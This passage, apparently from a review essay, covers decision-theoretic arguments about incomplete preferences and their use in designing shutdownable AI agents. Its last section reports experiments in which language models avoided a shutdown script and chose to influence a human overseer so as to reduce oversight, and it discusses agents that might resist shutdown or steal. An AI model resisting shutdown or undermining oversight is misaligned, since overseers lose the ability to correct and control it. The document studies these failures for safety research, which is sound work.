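The same commenter thought that coherence arguments could not establish that AI is dangerous without a separate reason to expect it to have goals. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, published by AI Impacts, defends the more modest claim that coherence creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. This pressure is easy to understand for an agent with circular preferences, which can stop losing money by changing them. It is weaker for an agent with gaps in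 its preferences, because the agent can avoid losses without filling them.

### Bales's objection to the argument

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the coherence argument, but because of continuity rather than completeness. Bales accepts that there are exploitability arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds none for continuity. For example, an AI that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might pay a penny to avoid any risk of it, however small. This preference violates continuity but doesn't expose the AI to a guaranteed loss, and Bales sees no reason why a capable AI would have to avoid such preferences.

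In a footnote, Bales says he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purposes. He wants to model how an AI behaves, and he takes Thornley to be asking whether it will decide by maximising expected utility. He doesn't develop this reply, and the contrast seems too sharp. When an agent refuses A− because it turned down A earlier, that refusal is behaviour, whatever happens inside the agent. So the distinction helps defenders of completeness only if an agent that behaves this way can't be told apart from one with complete preferences.

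Bales also doubts the second step of the argument. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no individual member has them. Companies compete fiercely, yet they keep this method, presumably because nobody exploits it much or because it has other advantages. An exploitable AI loses nothing unless someone has the knowledge and the means to exploit it, or events happen to produce the same sequence of choices. Satisfying the axioms would also not protect the AI from fraud or threats.

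Making an AI immune to every possible exploitation would also take effort that designers could spend on other improvements, such as better financial reasoning. Exact maximisation of expected utility is computationally intractable if the AI describes the world in enough detail. Bales concludes that full immunity is probably not worth the effort and computation it would require. But he allows that pressure to avoid exploitation may bring AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation than they would otherwise be.

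In a summary of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Harris lists a third claim that Bales rejects, which is that we could predict an AI's behaviour if we knew that it maximised expected utility. But the prediction also depends on what the AI values.

### What an observer would see

Several commenters argued that gaps don't matter if they don't show in an agent's behaviour. They took decision theory to be about what an agent does, not how it represents its preferences internally. Suppose an agent follows Thornley's policy of never taking anything worse than an option it has turned down. It swaps the egg for the album and then refuses A−. A utility function that ranks the album at least as high as the egg, and A− below both, fits these choices.

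The point applies to more than single pairs. An agent might have a money-leaning and a love-leaning utility function and choose one plan for its whole life, from a range of plans that includes coin tosses between any of the others. If it prefers no other available plan to the one it chose, its plan is best under some fixed weighting of the two functions. An observer who saw it carry out the plan could always describe it as maximising a single utility function. But the observer would have to work out the weighting afterwards, because the agent's preferences didn't determine it in advance.

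Thornley replied that coherence arguments can't be only about behaviour. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money, and we might expect a more capable version to stop. But if it cares about the sequence of swaps, it may be getting what it wants. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, so we can't predict anything from the claim that an agent maximises one of those functions. To get a prediction, a defender of the coherence argument must say what the agent has preferences about, and we can then check whether those preferences are incomplete.

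Suppose we know that an agent cares about what it ends up with, and that it prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg. We make three offers:

1. It may have the egg or the album. Suppose it takes the egg.
2. It may swap the egg for the album. Suppose it does. If its preferences haven't changed and it never acts against them, it prefers neither.
3. It may swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. An indifferent agent would accept, so if it refuses, it has a gap.

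Thornley's policy permits all these choices, so an agent that follows it can reveal a gap in as few as three decisions. If the agent accepts the last offer, we learn much less, because an agent with a gap might accept too. If the agent is software, we could repeat the test on fresh copies. If an agent with a gap accepted half the time, five copies would all accept only about 3 per cent of the time. But if such an agent always took the money in open choices, no number of copies would reveal the gap.

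It is much harder to establish that an agent has no gaps in its preferences. Twenty options form 190 pairs, and whenever the agent seems indifferent between the two options in a pair, we would have to try smaller and smaller improvements to one of them.

The policy may also gradually close gaps in the agent's behaviour. According to Thornley, the agent becomes functionally complete exactly when, for every pair of options between which it has a gap, it has turned down something it prefers to one of the two. For example, if it has turned down the egg plus a dollar, it can no longer take the plain egg, so it has to choose the album instead. He thinks this might take a very long time or never happen.

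A small example supports both sides. Suppose there are ten versions of the egg and ten of the album, each a dollar better than the last, and the agent has a gap between every egg and every album, for 100 gaps in total. If it turns down the best egg for an album, the policy rules out the nine other eggs and so settles 90 of the 100 pairs. An observer who arrived after that refusal might well think the agent's preferences were complete. But the policy can never settle the choice between the best egg and the best album, because nothing in the set is better than either.

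The policy can also leave the agent without guidance. If the agent turns down the best egg on one occasion and the best album on another, the policy forbids both the worst egg and the worst album, even when the agent has to take one of them. A usable policy therefore needs a rule about which refusals count. If only refusals in the current series of trades count, the agent starts each new series with the same gaps in its preferences and may never become functionally complete.

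Two copies of the same agent may also come to behave differently. A copy that has turned down A+ must choose the album over the plain egg, while a copy that has turned down B+ must choose the egg over the plain album. Each copy's behaviour fits some utility function, but no function that strictly ranks the plain egg and the plain album fits both, and one that ranks them equally would not explain why the first copy refused A+. A utility function inferred from one copy would therefore not reliably predict what a newly built copy would do.

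### What follows from a gap

If a researcher shows that an AI agent has incomplete preferences, she has established that:

- No single utility function represents its preferences.

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the Complete Class Theorem do not show that this agent maximises expected utility. If it is also highly capable and reliably avoids dominated strategies, it is a counterexample to the coherence argument.

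She has not established that:

- The agent is safe. It might have a gap between two ways of seizing a power station and still prefer either to leaving the power station alone. Some designers hope to use gaps to make agents easier to shut down, but this depends on where the gaps are.
- The agent is aimless. It can work hard for anything that all its utility functions rank highly, and reject every option that is worse than another on all of them.
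- Anyone can exploit the agent. Planning ahead can protect it from money pumps.

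## Whether agents would complete their own preferences

An agent that can protect itself from money pumps doesn't need to fill the gaps in its preferences, but it might fill them anyway if that got it more of what it wanted. John Wentworth has argued that it would fill them, though he earlier defended the opposite view.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell reject a claim Wentworth made four years earlier in *Why Subagents?*, a post about financial markets. A loose reading of the coherence argument suggests that if nobody can reliably take money from an efficient market, the market as a whole maximises a utility function, and Wentworth wanted to know which one. He concluded that a market can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function, even if every trader in it has one.

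A committee in which every member has a veto is a simpler example. It swaps one thing for another only if all the members prefer the new one. If two members disagree about whether anchovy or mushroom pizza is better, the committee keeps whichever it already has. No utility function over toppings describes this, but nobody can exploit the committee either, because no member ever ends up with something they like less. Wentworth also argued that we can think of any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a committee of this kind. This resembles a multi-utility representation with one member for each function, combined with Bewley's assumption that the agent sticks with the status quo.

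The AI safety researcher Nate Soares convinced him that the model left something out. The traders could swap goods, but they couldn't sign contracts.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell use themselves as the committee. John and David have to share a pizza, and they get three chances to swap the one they have for another with a randomly chosen topping. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Their utilities are:

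| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Their vetoes block two swaps:

- Mushroom for anchovy: David would gain two points, but John would lose one, so John vetoes it.
- Anchovy for pepperoni: John would gain two points, but David would lose one, so David vetoes it.

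What they eat therefore depends on the order of the offers. If they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they end up with pepperoni. If they start with anchovy and are offered mushroom and then pepperoni, they keep the anchovy. In *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, Mu (2021) studies a single person who goes through a list this way, keeping her current choice unless she prefers the next item, and works out every pattern of choice that the procedure can produce.

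Making both blocked swaps would take John and David from mushroom to pepperoni and gain each of them a point. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract. John promises not to veto swaps of mushroom for anchovy, and David promises not to veto swaps of anchovy for pepperoni. The committee now has a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

The contract may be a bad deal for one of them if the two swaps aren't equally common. Suppose that on a quarter of evenings they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the other three quarters they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. David would then give up anchovy far more often than he gained it. They can fix this by randomising. When they sign, John makes his promise outright, but David's promise takes effect only with a probability of one third.

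| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Contract without randomising | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Randomised contract | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The randomised contract leaves the chance of anchovy at 75 per cent and gives pepperoni all the probability that mushroom had. Both men gain, and we don't need to know how strongly either feels about anchovy, because its probability hasn't changed.

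If the draw releases David from his promise, the committee will still refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy. But we can now give the committee a utility function, because one that ranks anchovy and pepperoni equally, with mushroom below both, fits everything it does with these three toppings.

### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if, for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The egg, the egg plus a dollar and the album fit the same pattern, so any agent who passes the sweetening test for a gap has strongly incomplete preferences.

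They argue that such an agent can always gain by randomly completing her preferences. She adds a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes her more likely to end up with C, and raising the second makes her less likely to. She sets whichever probability has the weaker effect to 1, then raises the other from 0 until C is exactly as likely as before. The only change is that she gets B in some cases where she would have got A.

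If preferences are not strongly incomplete, having no preference works just like indifference. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y, and prefers X to Z. She must have some preference between Y and Z, because otherwise she would have no preference between Y and either X or Z, and her preferences would be strongly incomplete. She can't prefer Z to Y, because then, by transitivity, she would prefer X to Y. So she prefers Y to Z. Options between which she has no preference therefore compare the same way with everything else, and we can give them the same utility.

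Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent who has them always has a reason to commit to more complete ones. This process stops only when a utility function describes the agent's preferences. In their words, "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". They add that if most economists are right to deny that a single utility function can describe a real market, somebody could earn a fee by arranging the contracts that would give the market one.

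The argument is more convincing for a committee than for a single agent. David and John each have complete preferences, and the contract raises the expected utility of both. Suppose instead that one person has the committee's preferences. On evenings that begin with mushroom, the commitment gives her anchovy instead, and she has no preference between the two. On evenings that begin with anchovy, it either changes nothing or gives her pepperoni, and she has no preference between those two either. So she never prefers what the commitment gives her to what she would have had without it.

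This case has the same structure as Hare's closed boxes. Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer the commitment, because it raises her overall chance of pepperoni, lowers her chance of mushroom, and leaves her other chances the same. Statewise Maximality allows her to decline it. The argument for Stochastic Dominance seems stronger, but a defender of gaps who rejects that principle has a reply to Wentworth and Lorell that David and John lack.

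### The weaknesses they admit

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it.

- Myopia. John and David are far-sighted when they sign the contract and short-sighted when they trade, since they judge each swap only by the pizza it brings. This is odd for a single agent, but it makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process shapes the preferences of a short-sighted agent in advance.
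- Changing values. If they could trade specific pizzas with other people, they might accept mushroom because vegetarians will give them sausage for it. Mushroom would then be worth more early in the evening than late, when there is less time to find a vegetarian. A contract would need to specify a policy for such changes instead of a fixed ranking.
- Shared beliefs. John and David must roughly agree about which offers are likely. Suppose David expects to start with mushroom on 10 per cent of evenings, while John expects 50 per cent. If John gives up his veto, David will give up his own with a probability of at most 22 per cent, and John will insist on at least 50. The two might be able to bet on their disagreement, but this contract is no use to them.
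- Bargaining. In the randomised example, both men gain if David's promise takes effect with any probability between one sixth and two thirds. John wants it to be high and David wants it to be low. If they can't agree, they keep their vetoes and sometimes eat mushroom.

### Looking further ahead

Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. Their committee judges each swap on its own, so it refuses anchovy even when it could trade the anchovy for pepperoni next. He proposed that agents instead compare whole sequences of trades. An agent rejects a sequence if another leads to something that ranks at least as high on all the agent's utility functions and higher on at least one. It may choose any of the remaining sequences. This extends his policy of never taking anything worse than an option already turned down.

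Suppose the committee has mushroom and knows that it can get anchovy and then swap that for pepperoni. Under Thornley's rule, it accepts the anchovy and may then keep that or take the pepperoni. It never ends up with mushroom, so a contract would not improve the outcome. The committee still has a preferential gap between anchovy and pepperoni.

Thornley argues that the loss gives an agent no reason to complete its preferences, whether or not it can see which trades are coming. If it can, it can avoid the loss without completing them. If it can't, it won't know that it missed the pepperoni. He accepts that a far-sighted designer setting a short-sighted agent's preferences may sometimes do well to complete them, but he points out that this differs from the usual coherence argument, in which the agent itself recognises the benefit.

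Even the designer may gain nothing by closing the agent's preferential gap. Suppose the agent must choose between the egg and the album in one of two equally likely situations, and can't tell which one it is in. In the first, taking the album would let it trade up to the egg plus a dollar. In the second, taking the egg would let it trade up to the album plus a dollar. The agent misses out if it takes the egg in the first or the album in the second. If it takes the egg with probability p, its chance of missing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first situation instead has a probability of 0.6, the designer can reduce the chance to 0.4 by making the agent always take the album. To reduce it to zero, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight could avoid missing out without closing its gap.

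Wentworth replied that even an agent that thinks ahead may not know which trades it will be able to make, and that small decision trees are a poor model of realistic environments. Thornley answered that an uncertain agent can treat a swap as a lottery. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it will be offered pepperoni next, and it would take that offer with probability p, accepting anchovy gives it pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise. Whether or not the agent prefers this lottery to mushroom, it can choose without pursuing a dominated strategy.

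That answers the objection for one swap, but the randomised contract gains by combining what happens on different evenings. An agent that compares plans covering all the evenings, and can toss a coin to choose between plans, must reject any plan that refuses both blocked swaps, because the randomised contract has a higher expected utility on both functions. The agent needn't sign anything or change its preferences, but it can no longer behave like the committee with two vetoes.

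Thornley also raised a problem for his own side, which is that even if agents aren't under pressure to fill their gaps, they may not resist having them filled. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences from change. An agent that prefers X to Y won't want to start preferring Y, since it would then choose the option it now likes less. An agent with a gap between the album and the egg has no such reason. If it came to prefer the album, it would choose the album, and it doesn't object to that now. Tim L. Williamson has argued that agents would often prefer to keep their gaps, because filling one changes other choices in ways they now consider bad. Thornley had read only a short version of the argument and didn't find it convincing.

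An agent can also benefit from acting as if she had preferences that she lacks. In *Preferences Under Ignorance*, Gossner and Kuzmics consider someone who makes many choices before learning what any of the alternatives is worth, and who can take an outside option once she finds out. She does best by choosing as if she had strict preferences among all the alternatives, even though she doesn't know which preferences would be right. This is probably because consistent choices concentrate her holdings in a few alternatives. She gains a lot if those turn out to be good, and can take the outside option if they don't. But her lack of preference comes from ignorance that will end, so the result doesn't show that someone who already knows two options well would gain by filling a gap in her preferences between them.

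### Petersen's rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, offers a formal reply to Wentworth and Lorell. He defines three properties:

- An agent is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, so its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss.
- An agent is opportunistic if non-forcing pumps don't work on it either. It never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would have allowed this.
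- An agent is invulnerable if it is both. Since every opportunistic agent is unexploitable, this amounts to being opportunistic.

The committee with vetoes is unexploitable but not opportunistic, because it may keep mushroom when two swaps would have brought it pepperoni.

Petersen's rule builds on strong maximality, which Bradley (2015) introduced in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under strong maximality, an agent first discards every option to which it prefers another. It then discards any option that it finds exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeats this step until there are no more to discard. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and has a preferential gap between A and C. Ordinary maximality would allow C, since the agent prefers nothing to it. Strong maximality excludes C because the agent finds it exactly as good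 as B, which has been discarded. The second step matters only if preferences aren't fully transitive, since otherwise the agent would prefer A to C. Bradley shows that at least one option always remains if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura-consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

Petersen adds a condition about the past and calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent may follow a plan if:

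1. the plan is strongly maximal among those now available, and
2. at no earlier point did the agent prefer another such plan to it.

In Chang's pump, the rule has the same effect as Thornley's policy. Once the agent holds the album, the plan to take the soured egg passes the first condition but fails the second. The agent uses the second condition only to choose among plans that are already acceptable, so the condition never makes it act against a preference.

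Petersen proves that the rule makes an agent invulnerable, and he does so for different theories of how an agent should plan:

- A naive agent picks a plan that looks acceptable now and looks again at each later point. Under the rule, any plan that was acceptable at the start remains acceptable, and any continuation that looks acceptable later was acceptable at the start. The agent therefore can't drift into a soured option. This also holds under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
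- A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. Strong maximality alone doesn't make it opportunistic, but the full rule does, and the proviso about probabilities is no longer necessary.
- A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer to deviate. It is invulnerable more or less by definition.

The proofs assume that the agent's preferences don't change, and cover decision trees of any finite size. They refute the claim that an agent must maximise utility to avoid dominated strategies. They don't show that breaking the rule is irrational, so they leave open Gustafsson's objection that options already passed up shouldn't count. Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. In its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, he acknowledges that incomplete preferences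 may conflict with consistency over time "even in mundane decision problems", and looks for the most permissive rule that an agent can use.

### Trammelling

A rule that protects an agent from loss might also narrow its choices until it acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling, and he distinguishes agents that know what choices they may face from agents that don't.

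For agents that know, he and Eric Chen argue that no trammelling occurs. Their example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. The agent chooses a whole plan at the start, and the rule doesn't later remove any plan it allowed then. This part of the case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

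Trammelling can occur when the agent gets new options it did not expect. An agent that chose the album over the egg plus a dollar, believing that this was its last choice, must refuse if it is then unexpectedly offered the plain egg instead. Petersen proves that the agent's choice remains as free as before if the surprise is only a new route to options it already knew about.

He also proves a limit on trammelling. If the options are sorted into groups so that the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups, then it can still choose the best option from any of the groups, however many surprises it meets. With the ten eggs and ten albums of the earlier example, this protects only one of the 100 gaps, so the limit may allow a great deal of trammelling.

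The theorem also requires the options to divide into such groups, and many gaps don't allow this. If adding a million dollars to the egg would make the agent prefer it to the album, the agent can rank the egg plus a million against both the plain egg and the album, but can't rank the plain egg against the album. The pizzas have the same problem, because everyone ranks sausage above both anchovy and mushroom. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the example that started the dispute. It suits artificial agents better, since a designer could try to create groups where no improvement to an option in one would make the agent prefer it to an option in another.

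### Design or behaviour

Wentworth replied that Petersen had defined trammelling too narrowly. In Wentworth's view, an agent that follows the rule picks one of many acceptable plans at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that match the plan, so all the narrowing happens at the first step. He didn't think it helped that nobody knew beforehand which plan the agent would pick.

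An example that Petersen gave in the discussion supports both of them. An agent knows in advance that it will make two choices and keep the item it picks each time. It chooses first between the egg and an improved album, then between an improved egg and the album.

| First choice | Second choice | Does the rule allow it? | A complete ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | Improved egg | Yes | Every egg above every album |
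| Improved album | Album | Yes | Every album above every egg |
| Improved album | Improved egg | Yes | Egg and album equal, each improved version higher |
| Egg | Album | No | None |

Petersen can point out that we could not have inferred from any single complete ranking that all three plans were possible. If we had assumed, for instance, that the agent was indifferent between the egg and the improved album, we would have concluded that it preferred the improved egg to the album and wrongly ruled out the second plan. Wentworth can point out that the agent will carry out only one plan and that a complete ranking fits whichever one it picks. The only plan that fits no complete ranking is the one the rule forbids, because the agent could have had the improved versions of both items.

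Petersen and Wentworth are describing different things. Petersen takes the agent's preferences from its design and asks which plans they permit before it chooses. Wentworth, as he realised during the exchange, takes them from its behaviour and asks whether the gap still shows once the agent is running. Petersen's approach is better for predicting what a newly built agent might do, or what it would do if we restarted it. For predicting how a particular agent will act for the rest of its plan, its behaviour matters more, and a gap that affected only its first step may not help.

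Wentworth cares about behaviour because he wants to use gaps to get an agent that won't use resources to cause or prevent its own shutdown, but still works hard for good results in both cases. Such an agent has to refuse swaps that use up resources in either direction, much as the committee refuses both of its blocked swaps. Petersen agrees that his rule doesn't guarantee this by itself, and says that Thornley's proposal for shutdown adds further requirements.

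## Preference gaps in the design and measurement of AI systems

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build AI agents that people can switch off. He states the shutdown problem as the task of designing an agent that:

- shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button,
- does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The second condition excludes agents that resist shutdown and also agents that seek it, because an agent that wanted to be switched off might misbehave on purpose. The third excludes trivial solutions, such as a machine that does nothing.

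### Why useful agents care about the button

In 2024 Thornley proved two results that suggest these conditions are hard to satisfy together. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the assumptions behind the first result. The agent can leave the button alone or make it more or less likely to be pressed. Its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of a result it prefers, and doesn't mind if probability shifts between results it is indifferent between. It plans by backward induction, and it cares whether it has interfered with the button only because of what follows.

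Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button if the agent leaves it alone, and a 10 per cent chance if it interferes. An agent that prefers the future with the button unpressed can raise the probability of that future from 50 to 90 per cent by interfering, so it interferes. An agent with the opposite preference tries to get the button pressed.

The second result, which depends on completeness, is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these two preferences. Suppose an agent earns money for its user and has no preference between a short life in which it earns $1,000 and a long life in which it earns $1,500. If its preferences are complete, it is indifferent, so one more dollar in the long life makes it prefer that life and gives it a reason to interfere with the button. One more dollar in the short life instead gives it a reason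 to seek shutdown. The agent has neither reason only when the two lives are exactly tied, and a useful agent has to care about the dollars that break ties.

Thorstad doesn't challenge the proof, but he doubts that it covers the most important case, in which people ask an agent to shut down because they fear a catastrophe. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request could change an agent's preferences in a similar way, because it is evidence that carrying on will turn out badly, and because an agent that cares about human wishes won't be indifferent to defying one. Thornley thinks that training may not reliably give agents such concerns, and he intends preference gaps as a safeguard in case it doesn't. He and Thorstad therefore disagree mainly about how likely an agent is to care so little about what people want that it ignores an emphatic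 warning.

The experiments that Thorstad reviews don't settle this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a separate test by DeepMind researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Continuing with the maths problems would have caused no harm, so these results are weak evidence of what a model would do if it had been warned of a catastrophe.

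### Gaps between lives of different lengths

Thornley's solution is to give up completeness, but only for comparisons between lives of different lengths. He calls a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. An agent satisfies his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, if:

1. it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
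2. it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

The agent that earns money would still prefer a long life with $1,501 to one with $1,500, but would have no preference between either and a short life with $1,000. This is the same pattern as with the egg and the album, except that no sum of money would give Thornley's agent a preference between a short life and a long one. Its trajectories therefore fall into separate groups, one for each length, as Petersen's limit on trammelling requires.

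Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Engineers can therefore train and measure a lack of preference, whether or not the agent has anything like a human attitude towards its options.

### Why the agent would not pay to delay shutdown

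According to Thornley, an agent that chooses at random between a short life and a long one need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. He argues that outside a simple test environment, no action fixes how long the agent will last. Whether or not it resists, there is some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so it is choosing between lotteries over the same lengths of life with different probabilities.

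Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting shutdown would cost it one paperclip.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 9 | 29 | 27 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, for the following reasons:

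1. If shutdown comes early, allowing it yields 10 paperclips instead of 9. If shutdown comes late, allowing it yields 30 instead of 29. Allowing is better at each length.
2. The only advantage of resisting is that it moves probability from short lives to long ones, and the agent has no preference between a short life and a long one.
3. An agent that has no preference between certain results will not pay to move probability from one to another.
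4. So the agent prefers allowing to resisting, and it never chooses an option when it prefers another that is available.

Step 3 is the extra condition needed when outcomes are uncertain. Thornley and colleagues call it If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. They compare an agent that violates it to someone who freely chooses to let a coin decide between two options and then pays to bias the coin. By the same reasoning, the agent won't spend resources to hasten shutdown. The argument applies only when resisting shutdown uses resources, but resisting will usually take at least a little time, energy or computing power.

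The condition conflicts with the multi-utility theory of incomplete preferences. To represent a gap that no improvement can close, that theory needs some utility functions that strongly favour late shutdown and others that strongly penalise it. On a function that only counts paperclips, resisting shutdown scores 27 and allowing it scores 12. On a function that also subtracts 20 points for a late shutdown, allowing scores 10 and resisting scores 9. An agent with both functions would have a gap between allowing and resisting, and might do either.

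Step 3 therefore requires giving up Independence. Thornley also relies on Negative Dominance, which likewise favours giving it up. An engineer may not mind if an agent violates Independence. But the conflict shows that preference gaps by themselves won't keep an agent from interfering with the button, so its training must also produce the behaviour in step 3.

The argument so far covers only choices in which one option is at least as good at every length. It doesn't tell the agent whether to make an investment that loses money if shutdown is early and makes money if it is late. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule for these cases too, which he calls Neutrality+. As Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it, the agent chooses lottery X over lottery Y whenever

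Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l).

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the agent's life has length l, and the sums run over all possible lengths. In the paperclip example, allowing scores 10 + 30 = 40 and resisting scores 9 + 29 = 38. The sums don't weight the lengths by their probabilities, so the agent acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down.

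The rule gives a score to every option the agent is likely to face in use, so its preferences among those options are complete. Thornley accepts this and says that the gaps affect the agent's behaviour indirectly. Designers create the gaps by training the agent on choices between definite lengths, and the gaps later lead the agent to ignore the probabilities of those lengths. Someone who observed only the finished agent in use might find no gaps.

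The rule also makes the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and stealing would make its owners almost certain to switch it off before it could earn another $100. It steals, because it gets $2 instead of $1 if they switch it off and $102 instead of $101 if they don't. Thornley replies that people can retrain an agent that lets them switch it off. He also concedes that an agent might arrange in advance for a device to resist shutdown on its behalf if the agent received good news, though he expects the cost to deter most such arrangements.

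### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues tested whether training can make agents choose randomly between shorter and longer runs. Their agents moved around small grids containing walls, coins and a button that delays shutdown. In the main example, a run lasts four moves, or eight if the agent steps on the button. The best coin it can reach in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3. An agent that is rewarded with the value of each coin it collects learns to press the button almost every time.

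Their alternative, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), groups runs through the same grid into a series. In run i of the series, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ was 0.9. If the first two runs were long, the reward for a third long run is multiplied by 0.9, while the reward for a short one is multiplied by about 1.11.

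These agents can't remember their earlier runs, so their best policy is to choose each of the two lengths with equal probability and then collect as much as they can. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises the expected reward over a series of more than one run does this. An agent that could remember its earlier runs would alternate between the two lengths instead.

They use two measures:

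- Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one, 0.47 if it splits 90 to 10, and 1 if it splits evenly.
- Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, counting only those it could have collected in a run of the length it chose.

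Cullen and colleagues extended the experiment to neural networks. They trained the networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of a grid with five possible courses of action. They tested it on 1,000 new descriptions, in which the coins were worth more than in training.

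| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, main example grid | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Neural network (PPO), new grids | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network (A2C), new grids | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Language model, new descriptions | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On new grids, the networks trained with DReST were 11 per cent (PPO) and about 17 per cent (A2C) more useful than those trained with the ordinary reward, perhaps because random choice kept them from fitting the training grids too closely. In one set of results, the language model trained with the ordinary reward pressed the button and took the better coin on all 1,000 test descriptions. The DReST model did this 436 times and took the lesser coin without pressing the button the other 564 times. It never chose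 any of the three inferior options. In a forum post also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the team names two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

These results show that a language model can learn to choose at random between lengths in multiple-choice questions. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would allow shutdown. In a further test with 100 prompts, Cullen and colleagues let the models influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer offered a higher expected reward but reduced human oversight, while not doing so was better at each length and kept the oversight. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. An agent that followed Neutrality+ would never have done so. The DReST model's rate is close to half, and it may have carried over its habit of choosing at random, which is what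 step 3 is supposed to prevent. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether training of this kind leads to Neutrality+ when outcomes are uncertain.

Another difficulty is that the reward formula divides by m, the most the agent could have collected, which nobody will know for realistic tasks. Thornley and colleagues therefore trained agents without the division, fixing one coin's value at 1 and varying the other's from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin's value was between 0.1 and 10, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

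### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that training agents in this way imposes a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Extra time is often valuable, and a neutral agent in a grid will keep choosing at random between a short run and a long one no matter how many more coins the long run offers. The usefulness scores don't reflect this loss, because they compare the agent only with what it could have done in a run of the same length. If the short run offered coins worth 2 and the long run coins worth 4, the ordinary language model would collect 4 each time and the DReST model about 2.9 on average, but both would score 1 for usefulness.

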